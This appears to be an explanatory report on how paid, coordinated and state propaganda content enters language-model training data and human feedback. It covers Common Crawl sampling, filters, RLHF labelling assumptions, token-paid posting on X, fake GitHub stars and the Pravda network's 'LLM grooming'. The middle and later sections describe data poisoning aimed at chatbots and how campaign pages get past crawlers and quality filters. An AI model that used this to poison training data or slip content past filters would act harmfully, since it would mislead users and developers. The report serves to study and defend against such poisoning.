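# Paid and Coordinated Content in AI Training Data and Human Feedback

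## Where training data and human feedback come from

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. These models learn from text, much of it from the web, and from human judgments about which of a model's answers are better. Both sources can include material that is not what it appears to be. Businesses buy reviews, one person can post under many names, and an annotator (someone whom a developer pays to label data or compare answers) may earn the same amount whether or not they work carefully. How such material affects a model depends on how web pages and human judgments enter its training.

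### Web text

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model goes through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts each next one, and adjusts its internal numbers a little when the prediction is wrong. This takes far more text than people could write, label or review by hand (Baack, 2024, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*). Developers therefore gather and clean the text with software, and nobody reads most of it before a model trains on it.

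Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that download a page, record the links on it and then download the linked pages. The large developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 after leaving Google. He wanted researchers and small companies to have the kind of web data that only search engines had. The organisation had three employees when Baack studied it, and it gives its archive away for free. According to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), its crawl of 5 to 18 October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts, and 830 million of the page addresses were new to the archive. Baack looked at 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for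 GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI built the first ChatGPT.

Even two billion pages are a small sample of the web. Common Crawl draws this sample by ranking web domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links. The score for a domain x is the sum of 1/d over all other domains, where d is the number of link steps from that domain to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1, and a domain two steps away adds 1/2. Common Crawl includes high-scoring domains more reliably and copies more of their pages. Staff told Baack that they chose this measure because it keeps out spam better than the alternatives. But it measures links between sites, not why somebody wrote a given page, so a paid post on a popular forum benefits from the forum's ranking.

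Common Crawl also deliberately leaves most cleaning to others. Its staff keep hate speech in the archive, for instance, because researchers may want to measure it. Spam is the only content they watch for and remove by hand, partly because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler. Site owners can block the crawler through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, and Baack names The New York Times and Facebook among those that block it from most or all of their pages. *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the publishers' group Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' sites and delete protected material. When professional publishers leave, other content, including paid posts, makes up a larger share of what remains.

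Developers then filter the text for duplicates and quality. The simplest deduplication software computes a short fingerprint of every page or paragraph and keeps one copy of any that match. To catch near-copies, it cuts documents into short overlapping runs of words and discards a document that shares too many of them with another. Quality filtering uses rules, such as dropping pages with hardly any full sentences, or a classifier, a small model that scores how closely a text resembles a sample the developer considers good. Baack calls the filters behind the popular versions of Common Crawl simplistic because they mostly target pornography and leftover page elements such as menu text.

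Neither quality filtering nor deduplication checks who wrote a text or why. A fluent paid review will pass a quality filter, perhaps more easily than a sincere one full of spelling mistakes. Twenty rewrites of one press release can pass deduplication if the wording differs enough. A later section reports how much propaganda has been found in Common Crawl.

### Human judgments

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To change that, developers use people's judgments, most prominently through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest form into four steps. Annotators rank different answers by a criterion such as helpfulness. If several people ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a reward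 model, a second model that scores any possible answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

The records that come out of the first two steps are preference data. To turn them into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), then

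P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The Bradley–Terry formula makes strong assumptions about labellers. It assumes they all judge on one common scale, so no set of scores fits if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also assumes that mistakes happen only because two answers are close in quality, that they become rare as the gap grows, and that each choice is independent of the others. The formula has no term for anything about the labeller, such as tiredness, a wish to finish quickly, or a payment from whoever made answer A. If such things influence a choice, training can account for them only by changing the answers'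 scores.

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for example, trains the language model directly on the preference data. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the starting model. DPO therefore makes the same assumptions about the labeller.

Paid comparisons are one of several sources of human judgments. On public voting sites, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Chatbot users can also press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These judgments cost the developer little, but the developer knows much less about who gives them than about paid raters.

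### What it means for data to have integrity

A dataset has integrity when each item is the evidence its users take it to be. Each item must come from the stated kind of source, so a "customer review" comes from a customer and a "human label" from a human. It must also be sincere, meaning the person meant what they wrote or chose, and independent of the other items people count alongside it.

Any one of the three conditions can fail while the others hold. If forty real supporters of a politician each post a text that the campaign sent them, and each believes it, the posts meet the conditions of source and sincerity but are not independent, because they repeat one author's message. An annotator who works alone but clicks without reading is independent but not sincere. Payment alone doesn't violate any of the conditions, since most annotators work for pay and a paid judgment can be honest,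 but it does give people a reason to violate them.

How much each condition matters depends on what the judgments are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own views to new cases, supplying evidence about some fact, and holding a kind of authority as a representative sample of the public. In the first role, annotators are supposed to copy the designers. In the second, an answer copied from a colleague adds no evidence. In the third, a person who votes ten times takes nine other people's share of the authority, even if every vote is sincere.

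Contamination is the presence of items that lack integrity, for whatever reason. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word more narrowly, for test questions that leak into training data.) Poisoning is contamination intended to change a model's behaviour. A shop that buys 500 reviews to fool shoppers contaminates the next crawl. If it buys them so that chatbots will recommend it, that is poisoning. The text and its effect on the model may be the same in both cases, but a shop that wants to influence chatbots has a reason to study the developer's filters and write reviews that get past them.

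### Why independence matters so much

Random errors in labels matter less when several people label the same item, because a majority vote can correct them. If five labellers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three (30.9%), four (36.0%) or all five (16.8%) are right. If all five instead copy one source that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, so paying five labellers gives the developer no more accuracy than paying one.

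The copied labels also look better. When five independent labellers of this kind all agree, they are right nearly 99% of the time, whereas the five copiers always agree and are right only 70% of the time. Coyne describes two standard checks on annotators' work: agreement between annotators and comparison with answers the designers wrote themselves. A developer who used only the first check would rate the copiers as the best team available.

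Annotators who err in the same direction distort a reward model more than the same number who err at random. Suppose response A is slightly better than response B, with a true reward gap of 0.4, so honest annotators choose A about 60% of the time. If a fifth of the annotators click at random, A's share falls to 58%. The reward model then underestimates the gap but still scores A higher. If that fifth always choose B instead, because they share a plan or a bad source, A's share falls to 48% and the reward model scores B higher.

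Statisticians summarise the loss with an effective sample size. The average of n independent labels, each with variance v, has variance v/n. If every pair of labels has correlation r, the variance grows to (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). So n correlated labels are worth only as many independent ones as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 labellers and r = 0.2, the result is 4.8, so the group is equivalent to about five independent labellers. Hiring more adds little because the result cannot exceed 1/r. Even ten thousand labellers with the same correlation are equivalent to about five. Lowering the correlation has a much larger effect, making the original hundred equivalent to 17 at r = 0.05 and 50 at r = 0.01.

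Here r is the correlation between labellers' errors, which differs from how often they agree, since good labellers agree because they are right. Estimating r requires some questions with known answers. The formula covers only variation around the average. If all hundred labellers share a preference for long answers, their average will be wrong however large the effective sample is.

Annotators can raise r without coordinating. This happens when they all misread ambiguous instructions in the same way, or when several of them consult the same chatbot. Web text has the same problem, but it is harder to measure there because a hundred pages praising a product may come from a hundred buyers or from one agency.

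### What developers disclose

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on an official template. These summaries have given outsiders a new source of information since the Act took effect for these models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

The summaries show that the pipeline described above is still current for web text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl and the company's own crawler, GPTBot. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl, along with the company's crawler, ClaudeBot. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family,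 names no dataset and refers only to public material from sectors such as education, government and law.

The companies write less about human judgments. Anthropic lists preference data among its training text and says that it may train on chats when users press a feedback button or otherwise allow it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 adds that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google lists human-preference data and user chats. OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data, some of it with experienced professionals, and that it may train on ChatGPT and Codex conversations. It does not mention preference comparisons.

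All three companies also train on text that models wrote. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 for this, along with specialised models that can generate examples for tasks such as instruction following and safety. OpenAI also said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The three summaries do not specify how many of the judgments behind these systems come from people and how many from models. They also omit how many annotators took part and how many people judged each pair of answers, so outsiders cannot estimate an effective sample size.

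Researchers who grade the summaries have found them lacking. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a scoring method, which the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin applies in *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that lack one. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. According to the lab's earlier post, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most providers name Common Crawl but not which of its dated crawls they used, and none lists the websites that it crawls itself. Someone who finds a paid campaign in one month's archive therefore cannot tell whether a particular model trained on it. The French company Pleias earned an A+ on both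 counts, which shows that better disclosure is possible, at least for small developers with open data.

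## Paid posting and bought popularity

Incentivized content is posts, reviews or votes that people make in exchange for money, tokens or the chance of a reward. Payment distorts a dataset directly when developers train on the paid text, and it can do so indirectly when paid votes help other text pass a filter that selects for popularity.

### Paid, coordinated, inauthentic and false

Incentivized content is easy to confuse with coordinated, inauthentic or false content, but each can occur without the others. Coordinated content comes from several accounts following a common plan. Inauthentic content misrepresents who is behind it, as when one person poses as five customers. False content contains untrue claims.

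The Chinese social network Weibo pays people to correct misinformation. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) translates in full a May 2025 announcement in which Weibo offered money for annotations on other people's posts once the annotations pass review. Someone paid for such a correction may work alone, under their own name, and be right. Paid content can also be false. According to Techdirt's June 2026 summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, influencers hired by Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, faked winning bets in their videos.

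Some cases are harder to classify. A food blogger who discloses that the manufacturer paid for a review has produced incentivized content, but not inauthentic content, and the praise may be sincere. However, if the disclosure is in a banner or a "paid partnership" label outside the main text, software that copies the page may remove it along with menus and other page elements. The dataset then contains what looks like an ordinary review, although the blogger was honest with readers.

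When a sincere fan also earns tokens for posting, whether a post is incentivized depends on why the fan wrote it. A post the fan would have written anyway is not incentivized, but a fifth post of the day, written to climb a leaderboard, is. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart, so a dataset builder can at best record that the author stood to earn something. Even when every fan is sincere, payment can make support look greater than it is, because fans who earn rewards post more often and critics who earn nothing do not.

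A volunteer campaign with a shared script, like the one run by the politician's forty supporters in the previous section, is coordinated but unpaid. If the organisers only ask supporters to post on Tuesday in their own words, the reasons in their posts may still be independent. A prize draw for people who post would also make the campaign incentivized.

Platforms tend to prohibit paying for engagement at all. The *Developer Policy* of X (formerly Twitter) prohibits developers from compensating people for actions on the platform because this "results in inauthentic engagement". That rule makes sense for a platform whose users assume that likes are unpaid. It is too coarse for training data, because a paid correction may be good evidence about a fact but poor evidence about what people say unprompted.

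### InfoFi: tokens for posts on X

InfoFi, short for "information finance", was a group of cryptocurrency projects that paid people to draw attention to other crypto projects. The largest scheme was Yaps, from the company Kaito. Participants connected an X account and a crypto wallet, and Kaito's AI tool analysed their posts and awarded points. According to Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter*, their standing also depended on how many influential accounts, or "smart followers", followed them.

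According to an FAQ from Lumiterra, a project with its own Yaps leaderboard, Kaito weighted engagement by reputation and might award nothing to a post whose eligible engagement fell below a threshold. An LLM also judged whether the post was insightful and original. ForkLog reports that the points converted into Kaito's token, KAITO. Sponsors added their own rewards. Kaia, for example, offered $100,000 worth of its KAIA token for posts about Kaia.

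Participants found ways around these rules, which should have made spam unprofitable. Four Pillars' *Moneyballing InfoFi* describes people who posted AI-generated "good morning" and "good night" messages, tagged whichever reward programmes were running, and paid engagement networks to react. An originality check is a weak defence here, since an LLM can write any number of differently worded posts. In *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects*, Shahid (2026) writes, without giving a count, that bot networks and low-quality farms increasingly dominated the leaderboards because Yaps rewarded volume and engagement. Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, conceded much of this in a post quoted in The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). He wrote that over a year Kaito had tried tighter eligibility, higher thresholds and extra filters, but low quality and spam "largely remained".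 Hu put part of the blame on X's algorithm changes and on rival schemes, some of which had no threshold.

*Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) studies such payments more systematically on Farcaster, a social network with several token rewards. It finds that users who linked a wallet gained more followers, but that token rewards did not promote posts worth sharing and may have discouraged them. Farcaster's official rewards had no clear effect on how often people posted, but they seem to have shifted people towards posts that attract quick likes rather than reposts.

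On 15 January 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would no longer allow apps that reward users for posting, and blamed them for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". X cut the apps off from its API, the interface through which outside software reads and writes posts. The KAITO token lost roughly 15% of its value within hours. Kaito shut down Yaps and its paid leaderboards the same day, and Cookie, a competitor, closed its Snaps programme although sponsors had already paid for campaigns that were still running.

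Paid posting continued in other forms. Kaito moved to a service called Kaito Studio, where brands choose creators who meet set criteria and agree with them on what they will deliver. Kaito also began using its attention data for betting markets, opening two pilots with Polymarket on 11 February, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services vendor. One, on how much attention Polymarket itself would attract by the end of March, drew more than $1.3 million in trades. Cookie announced a similar move into prediction markets that month, BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports. Anyone who holds such a bet can profit by generating posts that move the measure, so these markets may give people a new reason to post insincerely.

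X itself continued to pay users after the InfoFi ban. Its Creator Revenue Sharing programme gave creators a share of revenue based on engagement until 7 September 2026, almost eight months after the ban. Torpey (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's X Sues Bitcoin Account Network It Says Farmed £207,000* that X sued two users in London that September. X alleges that they ran a set of Bitcoin accounts as one operation and collected at least £207,384 from the programme. It says the main accounts posted near-identical text within minutes of each other, once 11 seconds apart, while supporting accounts added replies such as "Massive" and "Bullish". No court has tested these allegations. X's replacement programme uses a narrower definition of original work and counts only views by paying subscribers on the main timeline.

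### Two figures from the InfoFi ban

Reports of the ban repeated two large numbers that are easy to misread. The first, 157,000, is the number of members in the Kaito Yapper community, a group on X that X also banned. Squiffs's *KAITO Plummets as X Bans InfoFi Rewards* attributes the figure to ZachXBT, a pseudonymous crypto investigator. Joining the group does not show that someone posted for tokens, let alone that the account was a bot, but Spirkovski's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* describes the members as a group that earned tokens by posting.

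The second figure, 7.75 million crypto posts by bots in one day, comes from Ki Young Ju, the founder of the analytics company CryptoQuant. On 10 January, five days before the ban, Ju wrote that bots had generated 7,754,367 posts the day before, an increase of 1,224%. ForkLog reproduces the post. Ju was explaining why X's algorithm suppressed posts about crypto and did not mention Kaito or InfoFi, although Spirkovski later wrote that CryptoQuant had attributed the rise to InfoFi. Ju also did not explain how the bots were identified or which period served as the baseline, though the percentage implies a baseline of about 586,000 posts. The figure is one company's estimate for an unusual day, and the share of the posts that InfoFi caused is unknown.

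It is also unclear how many InfoFi posts reached a model's training data. X's *Restricted use cases* prohibits developers from training foundation models on X's content, with an exception for Grok, the model of X's sister company xAI. Grok is therefore the model that most plausibly trained on these posts, although the exception is not evidence of which ones xAI kept. Other developers may have collected some of the posts from news sites and blogs that quoted them.

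### Popularity as a filter for training data

Bought votes can also affect what a model is trained on. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, explains how OpenAI selected web pages for GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers had found many unintelligible documents in Common Crawl, and having people filter a full crawl would have been extremely expensive. Instead, they built a dataset called WebText from pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. They took the score as a sign that other users had found a link interesting, educational or just funny.

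A three-point threshold is easy to meet because Reddit automatically counts a submitter's own upvote, so a link needs only two more. OpenAI used the same threshold for WebText2, a larger version of WebText that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes. OpenWebText2, an open imitation included in the dataset in *The Pile* (2021), combined the scores of all submissions of the same web address and dropped addresses with a combined score below 3. If its makers simply added the scores, three accounts could qualify a page by each submitting it once, without a vote from anyone else.

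Some developers relied on GitHub stars to choose code for training. GitHub is the main site for sharing open-source software, and its users star a project (a "repository") to bookmark it or show appreciation. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) introduced a model called PolyCoder. To train it, its developers downloaded repositories with at least 50 stars, up to about 25,000 for each of 12 programming languages.

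| Dataset | Collected up to | Popularity rule | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | December 2017 | Reddit link with 3 or more karma | About 8 million documents, 40 GB |
| WebText2 | October 2018 | Reddit link with 3 or more karma | 20.3 million documents, 96 GB |
| OpenWebText2 | April 2020 | Combined Reddit score of 3 or more | 17.1 million documents, 66 GB |
| PolyCoder's code | October 2021 | Repository with 50 or more stars | 38.9 million files, 631 GB before cleaning |

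Votes have served as preference data too. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs two comments under the same Reddit post and treats the one with the higher score as the better answer, but only if it was written later. This condition corrects for the extra time older comments have had to collect votes. It doesn't correct for purchased votes, and a few of those can reverse the label when two scores are close. Meta included the dataset in the open preference data for Llama 2's reward models in 2023, but it is not documented whether any of the votes had been bought.

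Stars were a poor guide to good code even without fraud. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on Java, JavaScript and Python files to compare several data filters. Keeping only repositories with five or more stars removed over 60% of the data, and the resulting model solved fewer programming problems in all three languages. In tests that hid a single line of code, the share of lines the model restored exactly fell from 64% to 54% in Java, 61% to 57% in JavaScript and 42% to 37% in Python. The smaller dataset could explain part of the drop, but the models diverged early in training, so Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that the starred files were also worse training material.

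Other projects filter by different signals. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes a filter for GitHub discussions that counts participants, a number that somebody with several accounts could also inflate. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes having an LLM grade code files from 0 to 10, training a smaller model to imitate the grades, and discarding roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of GitHub. Bought stars do not affect this score because it depends only on the file. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still describes rule-based filtering as the prevailing approach, but also reports a move towards scoring by language models. Most known cases of filtering by votes or stars are several years old, and the largest developers do not publish enough about their current filters to show whether they still use these signals.

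### Six million suspected fake stars

This kind of popularity has a thriving market. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) covers an experiment on social media engagement for sale, including prices and delivery speed. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched 326 million GitHub stars from July 2019 to December 2024. They counted a star as fake if somebody bought it, traded it for another star or gave it in return for a gift. Their definition therefore includes a star from a developer who likes a project and stars it to receive a gift. This report calls such a star incentivized, and it may be sincere.

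Their software, StarScout, looks for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and then becomes inactive. StarScout counts such accounts only if the repository has at least 50 suspect stars, because sellers often require a minimum order of 50. The other pattern is "lockstep" behaviour, in which a group of accounts keeps starring the same repositories at about the same time. They set StarScout to look for groups of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories, where each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within some 30-day period.

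The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million of them through the lockstep pattern. Many very popular repositories had a small number of suspect stars, probably because fake accounts also star well-known projects to look real. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories with a suspicious spike. A repository qualified if, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 suspect stars that made up over half of that month's total, and if suspect stars exceeded 10% of all its stars. This left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars, a little over 1% of all stars in the period. This smaller count is the better estimate of deliberate campaigns. At their peak in July 2024, such campaigns involved 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month.

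Nobody can check directly whether a star is sincere, so He and colleagues tested StarScout indirectly. It flagged 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware operation that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of all the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This strongly suggests something was wrong with them, though GitHub may have removed many for malware or piracy rather than for their stars. The evidence against individual accounts is weaker, since 57% of flagged accounts had disappeared, compared with 3.5% of a random sample.

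Fake stars did little to attract real ones. In a statistical model of monthly star counts, a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer after that. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month. Buyers may run weaker projects, so the later decline does not prove that fake stars drive people away.

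A training filter, however, checks only the number of stars. Fifty stars, the usual minimum order, would have exactly met PolyCoder's threshold. The damage is probably limited, because PolyCoder's makers collected their code in October 2021, before fake starring took off in 2022, and 84% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days. Many would have vanished before a developer copied them. Among the surviving campaign repositories that He and colleagues examined by hand, AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing. They did not look for any of these repositories in training datasets, so this route into training data is plausible but not documented.

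### Promotion aimed at chatbots

People now have a reason to buy posts and votes aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. A company can pay for Reddit comments, reviews or "best of" articles that name its product, in the hope that a chatbot will recommend it. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a paid comment can influence an answer as soon as the search finds it, and may stop doing so once a moderator deletes it. Influence through training takes longer, because the comment first has to enter a new model's training data. Reddit is an obvious target for both kinds of influence because Google and OpenAI signed agreements for access to its content in 2024.

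Each step of the training route is well established. People sell posts and engagement, crawlers copy public web pages, and OpenAI has selected pages by their Reddit scores. But no one has traced the InfoFi posts or the fake stars through to a change in a model's recommendations. New or obscure products are probably the easiest to promote this way, because a few dozen paid comments may make up most of the text about them.

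To separate the two routes, a researcher could ask a chatbot for recommendations with web search switched off. If the product disappears from the answers, the chatbot was relying on pages it had retrieved. If the product remains, the researcher could compare models from before and after the campaign. Because a product can also become popular on its merits, the comparison would need to include a similar product that nobody promoted. Developers could run this comparison more easily than outsiders, who usually cannot find out which web crawls went into a model.

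## How campaign content reaches web corpora

Nobody has traced a token-paid post into a language model's answers. Researchers have made more progress tracing state propaganda, because several groups keep lists of the websites that publish it and can look for those sites in training data. For a campaign page to influence a model through training, a crawler has to download it, the developer's filters have to keep it, and the developer has to train on it. The model must then learn enough from the page to reproduce its claims. Many pages fail at one of these steps, sometimes for a reason as mundane as the website's design.

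### The Pravda network

The main example is the Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, a group of about 150 websites that look like separate news outlets but republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. Because the sites are coordinated, a claim that appears on all 150 is no better supported than a claim on one.

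Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb it in training or find it when they search the web. That purpose would make the pages an attempt at poisoning, but outsiders have inferred it from how the sites behave. Leaked documents from a Kremlin-linked disinformation unit, obtained by Bloomberg, are more direct evidence of such a plan. According to International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot*, they describe 200,000 German web pages designed to manipulate the sources that AI systems use.

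### Getting into the crawl

The most detailed attempt to follow such pages is *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published in April 2026. The researchers first searched Common Crawl for pages from sites they knew belonged to influence campaigns. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

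DFRLab attributes the growth partly to how the site set up its robots.txt file and its sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers find its articles. Ordinary news sites use the same tools to attract search engines, so the settings are weak evidence of a plan to reach language models. DFRLab also suspects that Common Crawl had begun to rank the domain higher. Even so, the site added pages much faster than Common Crawl archived them.

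If a single crawl of 2.16 billion pages contained all 40,000 of these pages, they would make up about one page in 54,000. They could still be a large share of the text on a narrow subject, such as an alleged incident in one Ukrainian village. DFRLab expects them to skew future models' answers about Russian foreign policy, but the audit did not test this.

Glassbridge, a Chinese campaign, got much less text into Common Crawl's archive. Google's threat researchers identified it in 2024 as a group of websites run by Chinese public relations firms. Many of its pages contain no article text until a browser runs their JavaScript, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. DFRLab checked a sample of the archived pages and found no article text in them. But the websites also carry paid press releases in ordinary HTML, and Common Crawl archived the full text of those.

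### Getting past the filters

Like fluent paid reviews, state media articles usually pass quality filters. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a filtered and deduplicated version of Common Crawl, for pages from state media around the world. They found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets. State media of all countries, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, made up only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each crawl.

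Most of these outlets publish under their own names, unlike the Pravda sites. A page from the Russian broadcaster RT is good evidence of what the Russian government wants foreigners to read. It lacks integrity only when a dataset presents it as independent reporting.

Filtering also cannot restore sources that have left the crawl. Li and colleagues found that, among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when independent outlets blocked crawlers and their page counts fell several-fold. Li and colleagues classified outlets in every year by their 2025 labels, which count the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

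State media make up a larger share of web text in languages with little other content online. They supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual edition. In both languages, about 60% of the state media pages come from controlled outlets.

Some developers try to filter out propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared data for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first blocked websites on lists of known propaganda outlets, including ones banned in the EU, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Because the method filters by subject rather than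 position, it removes criticism of the war along with support for it. Bergmanis and colleagues justify this by noting that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so Russian text about them is one-sided anyway. They expect that some propaganda remains.

Filtering pages by the position they take would be more precise, but current tools make many mistakes. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders judged whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of websites missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream sites carried such material too. The best language model reached an F1 score of 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score means that a classifier finds most of the propaganda and rarely flags anything else. Smaller models often mistook pages about a narrative for pages that endorsed it.

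The Pravda network's pages are hard to count because ordinary newspapers use the same name. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl for 306 supposed Pravda domains and counted almost 2 million documents from 2024 alone. In Nemotron, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, these domains supplied 30 documents per million in the high-quality part and only 2 per million in the low-quality part. The search probably included well-known Ukrainian and Slovak newspapers called Pravda, since the counts go back to 2013 and two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Brandizzi takes the Nemotron difference as a sign that quality filters miss subtle propaganda, but a filter would be right to prefer those newspapers' articles. Brandizzi's analysis classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. A developer who blocked all these domains could therefore delete a lot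 of independent Ukrainian journalism.

### From training data to a model's weights

Researchers cannot read an article directly out of a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so DFRLab used text completion. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the original text. Meta had pretrained this model but not yet turned it into a chatbot, which made memorised passages easier to find.

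DFRLab tested Llama on a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. Llama also reproduced most of a press release on a Glassbridge site, in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted its documentary about the Iraq War. But DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023.

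DFRLab correctly concludes that appearing in Common Crawl does not guarantee inclusion in Meta's training data, but the failed test does not show that Meta excluded the site. Models memorise a passage much more readily when it appears many times in their training data, and the 17 copies were all of one article. Such repeats can survive deduplication. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, and removing duplicates across crawls as well reduces Li and colleagues' 118 million state media articles to 58 million. Llama's training data may also have included copies of the RT article from other websites.

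The completion tests provide no evidence about the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda content is newer. The audit shows that Pravda content is in the crawl, but not that it affected any model. Even a model that can complete RT's text may not endorse it, and may still answer correctly when someone asks whether the laboratories exist.

The best evidence that state-directed text can change a model's answers concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and articles from a state-approved news app. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages that matched these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share reached almost 24% among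 documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of official outlets would have missed most of them.

To test commercial models, Waight and colleagues supplied the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from this material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. The researchers also trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on 6,400 scripted articles. Its Chinese answers were then more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less.

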